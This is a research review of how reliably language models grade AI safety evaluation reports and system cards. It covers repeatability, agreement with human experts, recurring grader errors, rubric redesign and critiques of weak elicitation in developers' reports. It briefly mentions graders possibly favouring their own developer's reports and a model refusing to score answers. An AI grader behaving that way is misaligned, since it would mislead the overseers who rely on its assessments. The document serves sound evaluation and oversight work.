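The last column shows the share of results for which the model made no inconsistent step. Even the best model achieved this less than half the time. The models almost always used the worst domain judgement as the overall rating, so most of the inconsistencies arose in the step from answers to signalling questions to domain judgements. A reader who saw only the domain judgements and the overall rating would find them consistent.

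Much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's inconsistency came from the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, where its judgement matched its own answers only 58% of the time, compared with 95% for randomisation and 99% for selection of the reported result. If the domains were independent, all five judgements would match its answers about 47% of the time (0.95 × 0.58 × 0.88 × 0.97 × 0.99), which is also about the rate observed. With no errors in the deviations domain, the rate would have been about 80%. That domain has seven questions with several branches, and human graders in Minozzi and colleagues' study also agreed least on it.

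The test is a little stricter than RoB 2, which lets graders override the flowcharts. Huang and colleagues treat the flowcharts and the worst-domain rule as fixed, so a sensible override would count as a failure. Overrides probably don't explain most of the failures, but one can't be sure without the models' reasons.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether models base their judgements on the right passages. It uses 1,048 ratings made with the older Cochrane tool, each supported by text that experts had quoted. Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of all the model's ratings were correct even though the passage it cited did not closely match the experts' quotation. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses".

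"Blind guesses" is probably too harsh a name for correct ratings whose cited passage doesn't match the experts' quotation. The researchers required an overlap of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model could cite a different sentence that supports the same rating. The result depends heavily on this threshold. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of "blind guesses" was 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1 and 46.5% at 0.9. The opposite error is harder to explain away. When the cited passage closely matched the experts' quotation, the models still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases.

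Huang and colleagues ran each model once, with the randomness setting at zero, so their results don't measure consistency across repeated runs. They note that the same request can still produce slightly different outputs at that setting.

### Repeated runs and different models on other texts

Almost all the remaining evidence comes from 2026 studies of newer models, but the texts being graded are less like AI evaluation reports. In most of these studies, the models grade other AI systems' work using a rubric written for each task. A rubric for system cards would have to suit many different reports, so its criteria would probably be less precise.

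*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on software engineering tasks and uses language models to check some of the work. Experts wrote the criteria as yes-or-no questions, and the team removed any that at least two of three reviewers considered ambiguous, invalid or too prescriptive. The grader is instructed to check only whether a criterion is satisfied, not whether the criterion is good.

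In a test of repeatability, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about computer code five times. Each run required 510 judgements, an average of 17 per answer. The model gave the same judgement in all five runs for 99.2% of the 510, and its judgement varied for about four.

Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found lower repeatability in *FinResearchBench II*, where models grade financial reports written by AI research products. Over three runs, 91.0% of 6,625 judgements were identical. The figure was 93.2% for criteria about following instructions and 90.0% for criteria about insight, which leave more room for interpretation.

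The two figures are not directly comparable. Luan and colleagues used criteria written by language models and ran this test before removing the bad ones. They also put all of a report's criteria, often more than 100, into a single prompt. In *SWE Atlas*, human experts wrote and reviewed the criteria, and each grading prompt contains only one. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could the choice of model. The 99.2% is therefore a reasonable guide to what careful design can achieve, but not to what users will get with every rubric and model.

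Different models agreed less than one model did with itself. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models on 1,306 judgements:

| Pair of models | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.74 |

The repeated runs of Claude Opus 4.5 had an average kappa of 0.98. This agreement doesn't show that the criteria leave almost nothing to interpretation, because a different model would have answered some of them differently every time.

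Small disagreements between models add up quickly across the financial reports. In a sample of 4,052 judgements, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro were unanimous on 85%. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if the three models agreed about it on all ten reports that answered the same query, which left 3,687 of 14,450 criteria (25.5%). That low figure is roughly what one should expect, since about 19% would remain if the models were unanimous 85% of the time on each report, independently.

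### Agreement between models and people

Luan and colleagues also report the largest comparison with people. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, were given the same 4,052 judgements to make as the three models. Kappa averaged 0.694 between a model and an analyst, and 0.622 between two analysts.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it answers more consistently than they do. Suppose two analysts each independently give the usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. They agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them 90% of the time. However, if the usual answer is wrong, the model is wrong every time.

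Disagreement among the models was some indication that a criterion was difficult. The analysts were unanimous 83% of the time when the three models were unanimous, and 40% of the time when the models were split. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same answer on all but 38 of 2,867 judgements. This is good evidence that models can apply narrow criteria about financial reports, though these were presumably the easy cases, since the analysts all agreed with each other.

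Agreement with people was higher still in *SWE Atlas*, where kappa was 0.78 to 0.88 for three models on 200 judgements. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades AI models' answers, found that models agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. An LLM grader could also refuse to read the biology section of a system card, so the rubric would need a rule for grades that are missing because of the grader rather than the developer.

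A language model can rank items in roughly the right order and still score them too high, as in *FUSE* (2026). Three experts in chemical and biological safety, who agreed closely with each other, scored 50 transcripts for defence and 50 responses for harm. The model's rankings were fairly similar to theirs, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but its scores were on average 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. If an aggregation rule used a fixed pass mark, that difference could matter more than the ranking.

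More detailed rubrics did not always bring models' ratings closer to people's. *DEER* collected ratings from two experts for each of 45 research reports. Dividing the rubric into many small items lowered the average correlation between five models' ratings and the experts' ratings, while adding expert guidance for each task brought it to its highest level. This is weak evidence about a system-card rubric, but it is a reason to test a detailed version before assuming it is better.

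*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in form to an AI evaluation report. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 research problems based on their own papers, and AI agents wrote follow-up papers. An LLM grader checked whether each paper was honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. The grader could also read the agent's code and logs, which someone grading a published system card normally can't.

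The scientists read some of these papers and criticised them, without knowing which agent had written which. The researchers then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the grader had reached the same view:

| What the criticism was about | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its aim | 41 | 100% | 100% |
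| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect score in the first row may partly reflect how poor the papers were, since none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. One disagreement illustrates the decline in the other two rows. A scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, but the grader had rated the discussion of earlier work as substantive, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others. A grader could similarly give a system card credit for citing a threat model that has no real connection to the test.

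### Why stable answers can give unstable ratings

An overall rating can be much less stable than the individual answers it is based on. Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria, and a second run repeats the first run's answer to each with probability 0.99. If the changes are independent, the second run repeats all 30 answers with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. At least one answer changes in roughly a quarter of second runs, although the average number of changed answers is only 0.3.

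| Repeatability of each criterion | All 10 answers repeat | All 30 answers repeat | All 60 answers repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |

If the changes are correlated, they will occur in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where either all 30 answers change or none do, 99% of second runs would give the same answers as the first.

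If a model changes its answer on one criterion when it grades a report again, the overall rating may change a little, a lot or not at all. If the rating is the mean of 30 yes-or-no answers, one change moves it by about 3 percentage points. If a report must meet all 30 criteria to pass, the effect depends on the report. Suppose the model gets each criterion wrong independently with probability 0.005, which makes each answer about 99% repeatable. A report that meets every criterion will pass in only 86% of runs, and two runs will give it the same overall rating 76% of the time. A report that clearly fails three criteria will fail in practically every run, because the model would have to get all three wrong in the same run to pass it.

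Lee and colleagues found this difference between criteria and overall grades in practice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times:

| Share of cases in which all four runs agreed | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria about the research direction | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Criteria about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Whether the submission passed on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
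| Whether it passed on integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it passed on all three conditions | 100% | 98.1% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude graded individual criteria more consistently than GPT-6 Astra, but it gave the same overall grade in all four runs to only 30 of the 52 submissions, compared with 45 for GPT-6 Astra. A submission passed a condition only if it satisfied every criterion, so changing the answer on one criterion did not always change the result. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's changes more often affected the criteria that decided whether a submission passed, while GPT-6 Astra's more often affected submissions that had already failed for another reason.

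GPT-6 Astra's two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look, because it never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness. Its combined verdict on those two conditions was always a fail, and any grader that failed every submission would get the same score.

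## Why can a stable grade from a language model still be wrong, and what helps?

Averaging repeated grades removes only the errors that vary from run to run. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), five language models filled in a 21-question checklist for 38 research papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that sort patients into groups by how their symptoms change over time. Each yes-or-no question is about whether the researchers reported a certain detail of their method. The models gave stable answers when they were run repeatedly on part of the material, but on one question they matched the human rating only about 10% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

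### Errors that repeat

That question was about whether the paper showed a plot for every statistical model the researchers had tried. The language models often answered "yes" when they found a single plot. They made the same mistake on a question about the number of patients in each group, where the human raters answered "no" unless the paper gave the numbers for every statistical model. In both cases the language models gave credit for something that resembled the required information. A language model could easily make the same mistake with a system card in which the developer reports confidence intervals for only one of six benchmarks.

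A grader can also answer "no" because it overlooked something. For each question, van der Kuil's team gave the models only the ten passages, of about 1,000 words each, that best matched it. Ten passages cover most of a journal article, but probably less than half of the misalignment section in Anthropic's Risk Report. If the search misses the footnote that contains the answer, it will usually miss it again on the next run, so the grader will repeat its wrong answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI safety reports.

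Some graders avoid part of the scale. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) compared two people with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, on 118 test conversations with a chatbot for Westminster City Council's website. On conciseness, graded from 1 (too verbose) to 3 (succinct), the model avoided the 1 and favoured the 2. It was still harsher than the people overall, because they typically gave a 3. This finding is limited to one small model and one rather subjective measure, on which the two people agreed only moderately. The researchers found no systematic difference on the other six measures. A grader that did the same with STREAM's three levels would give half a point both to reports that disclose nothing and to reports that had earned the full point.

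Other graders are too generous. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 artificial chatbot conversations and found its scores 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its errors also depended on the criterion. When judging response length, it recognised 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

A language model might also favour its own writing or its developer's. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models gave higher scores to responses from the same model, and to longer responses whatever their quality. Those studies are about models' answers, and no one seems to have measured whether Claude grades a report by Anthropic more leniently than Gemini does.

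One comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch offers slight reassurance that graders don't favour their own model family. Gemini and Claude graded research reports by AI agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, using narrow yes-or-no criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini put Google's agent 0.04 ahead of OpenAI's, while Claude put it 0.07 ahead. If Gemini had favoured its own family, its gap would probably have been the larger one. But this is a single case, and broader criteria would leave more room for favouritism.

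Taking the majority answer of several models helps less if they share a tendency. Knights and colleagues also had eight models look for 23 themes in 721 responses to a satisfaction survey, and compared the results with a human analyst's labels. The larger models reported many themes that the analyst had not. Only 21% of the themes reported by one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the analyst's. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers considered the best compromise, had an F1 score of 0.38 for detecting themes. When they counted a reported theme as correct if at least three of the five better models agreed on it, F1 scores rose to between about 0.67 and 0.78. The models therefore tended to report the same extra themes. Either the analyst, who had more than 16,000 decisions to make, overlooked these themes, or the models shared a tendency to see themes that weren't there.

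### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still miss a serious error that no criterion covers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with medical questions from three benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 model answered each question. Two other models chose which of 13 kinds of error could fit that answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or an omitted safety step. For each kind that both chose, another model put one such error into the answer and changed nothing else. Software checked the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. The grader scored the original and the altered answer separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

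Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or how clinicians managed the patient.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the two answers. Farrow and colleagues use a measure where 1 means that the original answer always scores higher than the other and 0.5 means that the rubric doesn't distinguish between them. HealthBench did best, but reached only 0.599. The rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care, because rubric writers can foresee those errors. They did much worse on wrong doses and numerical thresholds, although the clinicians agreed strongly that these mattered. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe one.

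When the team regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two other models, ties were still the most common result, so changing the grader did not solve the problem. Including a criterion about the specific fact that the error had changed did help. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, removing the criteria about specific facts raised the share of ties among the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

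These are short medical answers with artificial errors, so the rates will not carry over to system cards, but the mechanism probably will. A system card that gives a score as 61% in the text and 16% in a table can still pass a criterion that only requires the developer to report the score.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added a criterion for each kind of error. The grader then caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. That would be a constant problem with system cards, since the model under test is usually newer than the grader's training data.

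The second remedy was to check each claim in an answer against search results. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody verified whether those claims were wrong. This check would be of limited use for a system card's central claims, because they are often about private tests that no outside source describes.

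### Rewriting the criteria

van der Kuil and colleagues treated disagreement between people and models as a sign that a question was badly written. They looked for questions with low agreement, read the models' explanations and revised the checklist, with advice from eight experts. They replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, split questions that asked two things at once, removed "if so" follow-ups, and kept to information that a paper could reasonably contain. For example, they split the question about group sizes in two, so that one part covered the final statistical model and the other covered all the models tested. A paper with partial information now gets one "yes" and one "no", and the grader doesn't have to decide whether partial information is enough.

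Fleiss' kappa among the five models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same 38 papers. It was also about 0.60 on papers about school achievement and youth delinquency, which the team had not used to find the bad questions.

Some of the gain may have come from dropping questions rather than rewriting them. The team removed several of the hardest questions, including the one with 10% agreement, which would have raised kappa even if every other question had stayed the same. For the original 38 papers, they converted the old human answers to fit the new questions instead of asking people to answer again. The two new topics are a fairer test of the revised checklist, but there is no result for the old checklist on them. Higher agreement on individual questions did not always produce a better ranking. For GPT-5 mini, kappa with the human rater rose from 0.52 to 0.73, while the correlation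 between its ranking of the papers and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

Removing the middle grade also avoids arguments about partial information. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with nine human annotators on 303 research reports written by AI agents. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict), was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three verdicts ("satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied"). It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 with two verdicts, an average gain of 18.5 points.

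Much of this gain probably comes from merging two of the levels. Sharma and colleagues made the two-level version by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so two graders who had split between those verdicts now agreed. If all verdicts were equally common, even a grader that guessed at random would go from about 0.33 with three levels to 0.50 with two, a gain of 17 points. The result shows that two levels are easier to agree on, but it doesn't show that the models read the reports better.

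Merging the levels also discards information. Under STREAM, a report that now earns half a point would get nothing. It would be better to ask separately, for each criterion, whether the report contains everything on the minimum list and whether it contains the further information. Code can then convert the two yes-or-no answers into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. This follows how van der Kuil's team split their question about group sizes, but nobody seems to have tested it on STREAM.

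Sharma and colleagues also tested changes to the rubric's wording. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement by 1 to 4 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points, perhaps because the rewriting changed what some criteria meant. A rubric rewritten by a chatbot is therefore worth comparing with the original on reports that people have already graded.

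### Five ways to prompt a grader

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested more elaborate methods. It compared five ways of using a model as a grader on four sets of texts that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average error for GPT-4.1, the strongest grader overall, as a percentage of each scoring scale. A dash means there is no result for that method.

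| Method | How it works | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The whole rubric goes into one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | A separate prompt checks each required item | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | A model divides the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
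| Prompt optimisation | Software tunes the prompt on artificial examples | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The single rubric was best or close to best on every set. Its advantage was large for harmful requests and DNA logs, but on essays and biology the leading methods were too close to tell apart. RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker baseline graders, not the other four methods.

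On harmful requests, four of the five models had almost the same error with the rewritten rubric, 43.6% or 43.7%. The rewritten rubric probably led them all to make the same mistake. Someone who checked only whether these models agreed could easily have taken the result for a good sign.

Smaller models sometimes did better with one item at a time. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% with the single rubric to 15.5% with the list of items. But on the DNA logs, all five models did worse with the list.

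The logs can be tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so length alone did not make the graders fail. However, they were judging how far an agent had got with a task, which is easier to see than a missing sentence in a report. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and their graders produced one score for each text, whereas someone applying STREAM needs an answer to every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate prompt for each criterion, so that the grader's judgment on one doesn't influence the next. RAND's results are a reason to test separate prompts against a single prompt before paying for 28 of them.

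### Separating the grader from the report

If a model gives a report a higher grade than a person does, the model may be generous to all reports or only to this one. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a family of statistical models that can tell these cases apart. In a simplified form, the score that grader j gives to report i is:

score(i, j) = average + report(i) + grader(j) + interaction(i, j) + noise

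The report term is positive for a report that all graders score highly, and the grader term is positive for a grader who scores all reports highly. The interaction is the amount a particular grader consistently adds to or subtracts from a particular report's score. Noise is the part of the score that changes from run to run.

Suppose a person and a model grade three reports out of 10:

| Report | Person | Model | Difference |
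|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| R | 4 | 8 | +4 |

On average, the model grades 2 points higher than the person. Subtracting 2 from all its grades would make the averages equal, but would leave P and Q 1 point below the person's grades and R 2 points above. The overall average is 7, R's term is −1 and the model's is +1, which predicts a grade of 7 for R. The model gave it 8, so the remaining +1 is interaction or noise. If the model gives R an 8 in every run, the extra point is mostly interaction, and someone should check what the model is giving R credit for.

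The institute's version treats the grades more carefully, as bands on a hidden continuous scale, because the step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 8 to 9. It also gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The same approach can test for favouritism by adding an interaction between the grader and the source of the text. There would be an interaction if, for example, Claude scored Anthropic's reports a point higher than Gemini did, while the two agreed on Google's reports. It would take human grades to suggest whether Claude was too kind or Gemini too harsh.

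Dubois and colleagues use simulated data, so their examples show what the method can detect but not how real graders behave. The method also compares graders only with each other, so the equation would be the same even if the person was wrong about report R.

### A procedure for one criterion

An invented case illustrates how these results can be combined into a procedure. Virologists have marked a model's written answers on a benchmark, and the grader is applying STREAM's criterion on the human marking process.

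1. Split: a person turns the criterion into four yes-or-no questions, once for all reports: one each for the markers' instructions, blinding, the number of markers per answer and how they settled disagreements.
2. Find: the grader searches the whole report, including the appendices. It finds the instructions in an appendix, and a sentence in the main text about two virologists who marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. A later chapter mentions that reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, but those reviewers were reading red-teaming transcripts.
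3. Quote: the grader copies each passage word for word and names the test it is about. Software checks that the words really occur in the report.
4. Answer: the grader answers "yes" to the first three questions and "no" to the one about disagreements. It may also answer "cannot tell".
5. Calculate: ordinary code applies STREAM's rule and awards half a point, because the missing information counts only towards the full point.
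6. Compare: a model from another developer repeats steps 2 to 4. It credits the passage about red-teaming and answers "yes" to all four questions, so a person reads the two sets of quotations and decides. Answers of "cannot tell" and quotations that fail the software check also go to a person.

The calculation in step 5 has the strongest support, because the models in Huang and colleagues' study often broke RoB 2's rules for combining answers. Code that applies the rules correctly won't make that mistake, but it will still turn a wrong answer into a wrong grade.

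The evidence for splitting criteria and for sending disputes to a person is reasonable but indirect. Luan and colleagues found that financial analysts were unanimous much more often when the models were unanimous too. When van der Kuil and colleagues ranked papers using only the questions on which people and models usually agreed, the models' rankings correlated with the human rankings at about 0.58 to 0.93. With the low-agreement questions, some correlations were close to zero or negative. A person's time is therefore probably best spent on the criteria that cause the most disagreement.

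There is less evidence that quoting makes the answers more accurate. Van der Kuil's team asked for a brief rationale and a quotation before each answer, but did not compare this with a prompt that asked for the answer alone. In Huang and colleagues' study, models often gave the wrong rating even when they had cited the right passage. A quotation still helps the person who settles a dispute, who can see at once that the passage about red-teaming belongs to a different test. It doesn't help that person check a "no", because there is nothing to quote.

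Worked examples in the prompt may improve accuracy a little. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a model five graded examples before it marked students' chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong.

A person should also check a random sample of the answers on which the two models agree, since models can make the same error. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The person should answer before seeing the models' answers, which could influence their own.

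The search in step 2 is the least tested part for long safety reports, but Farrow and colleagues' method suggests an easy way to test it. Someone could take a copy of a real system card, delete the sentence about blind marking or move it to a distant appendix, and run the grader again. The right answer is known in advance, so a few dozen such edits would show how often the grader credits missing information or overlooks information that is present.

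## Does a high grade mean that the evaluation supports its safety claim?

A grader who finds every relevant sentence and applies every criterion correctly can still give a high grade to an evaluation that doesn't support the developer's claim. STREAM and Audit Cards both grade what a report discloses, so a bad test described in full can get a higher grade than a good test described briefly.

Suppose the developer of the invented virology report, in which a model scored 61 out of 100, rewrites it using STREAM as a guide. The new version states that the model had one attempt per question and no web search. It describes the experts who checked the answer key, gives a confidence interval, and explains that the developer decided before the test that a score of 70 would cause concern. The report could now get full marks, although the test hasn't changed and nobody has shown that a model scoring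 61 is of little use to a novice.

A second developer gives its model web search and fifty attempts, has virologists mark the answers, and publishes only one paragraph about the evaluation because the details could help someone build a weapon. This report scores close to zero unless an independent party has confirmed the details it withheld.

A test's format can also keep its result from supporting a claim. Batalis compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can pick it from the list can't recall it, so a developer can describe a multiple-choice test perfectly and still overstate what the model knows. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Validating Claims About AI* about GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

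### Details that developers have reason to withhold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, has guidelines on how widely to share information from biological evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general method, models tested, main findings and limitations |
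| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The concern is that a public report could teach a malicious reader something or draw attention to a way of misusing the model. But the second tier includes much of what a grader needs to judge whether the evaluation is sound and supports its safety claim. A developer that follows the guidelines may publish a model's accuracy and general level of risk but keep the elicitation and detailed reasoning private.

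Many of the experts who discussed the tiers wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but there was not enough consensus to put this in the first tier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. This would let a grader judge how much effort the testers made, but not whether they used it well.

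The guidelines allow some omissions, but for benchmarks they recommend publishing one example question, with any hazardous details removed. None of the three reports graded in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* included one.

The right amount of disclosure can also depend on the result. Some experts argue for more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because there should be less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the level of risk. A developer that found a dangerous ability and handled the details responsibly would then get a lower grade on a completeness rubric than one that found nothing. A fairer rubric would have separate answers for "withheld, and a named third party has confirmed it", "withheld without confirmation" and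 "not mentioned". Confirmation matters because the Forum's members, who helped to shape the tiers, also benefit from withholding information.

### The 2025 critique of companies' reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint is that the companies don't explain how they get from results to conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully, but didn't explain why it thought o3 had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities, and supported this with six multiple-choice results and no human comparison. OpenAI also said its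 models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level hacking challenges. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient.

His other complaint is that weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. He gives these examples:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | How the higher score came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
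| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21, from Anthropic | 0.51, from METR | METR had tested the same model earlier, with its own methods |

Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because public information does not allow a systematic analysis. Anthropic had also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

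Giving a model several attempts can change its score a lot. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.15 and eight attempts, that is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 0.73. This is only an illustration, because a score of 0.15 need not be a success rate and a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason.

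Which score is more informative depends on the threat. An AI researcher can run eight versions of a program and keep the best one. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may not know which of eight protocols works without trying them all in a laboratory, so a score that counts any success could exaggerate the danger.

A completeness rubric would not have caught the DeepMind problem, because even if it required the number of attempts, a report that stated "one attempt" would get full marks. A soundness rubric would have caught it if one criterion was whether the model had as many attempts as a determined user would have. The comparability flag on an Evaluation Card would also have appeared, but only once both scores were in its database. To judge whether 0.72 is high enough to matter, a grader would need a criterion on support, such as whether the developer had stated in advance which score would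 change its conclusion.

The Meta case shows why a rubric needs a separate criterion for whether an evaluation supports its claim. Stein-Perlman writes that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right. But the test was no evidence for that conclusion, because the model scored 5% when it could have scored 100%.

Graders who assess each report separately can also miss a change in the developer's position. In the report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the report on Claude 4, it wrote only that its models were below the benchmark's threshold. A grader who read only the later report would have no reason to object to that statement.

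One reader of the post defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things for long or to keep learning, so even a high score may be weak evidence that the model is useful in real work. This argument is serious and could explain why a strong result is compatible with safety, but the developer has to make it in the report. The reader agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem.

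### What has changed since

Some developers now base their safety claims on safeguards instead of low test scores. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own framework. A developer that assumes its model is capable of harm has to show that its safeguards work. STREAM would still grade the biology benchmarks in such a report, but the safety claim would depend on the evidence that the safeguards work.

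Outsiders have had trouble checking those safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to test how well the final configuration worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

External review has grown. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments, two risk assessment exercises in 2026, and evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. METR had already partnered with OpenAI to evaluate o3 in April 2025.

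OpenAI now accepts part of the critique. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, it writes that the most useful reports specify what claim the set-up was designed to test. Developers don't always do the equivalent in their own reports. For example, readers of the Mythos 5.2 system card of November 2026 still could not tell which result would have crossed Anthropic's threshold. That is only one example, and someone would have to regrade recent system cards with the 2025 criteria to show how much practice has improved.

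### What a grader can verify

Grades also depend on how much the grader is able to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can do | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Run their own tests on several versions of a model and see a little non-public information | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice |
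| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, read logs and interview staff | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect all models and examine any decision | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses common to the whole industry |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Very little, since the aim is to rule out any material deception |

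In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

Someone who grades a published report has less access than even an AAL-1 auditor, because they can't run the model. They also can't tell whether the developer published only the most reassuring of several results. An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss this too, since auditors at that level take most of the company's statements at face value, but an AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of finding it. A rubric with a domain for selective reporting should therefore let most outside graders answer "cannot tell", and should record how much access the grader had.

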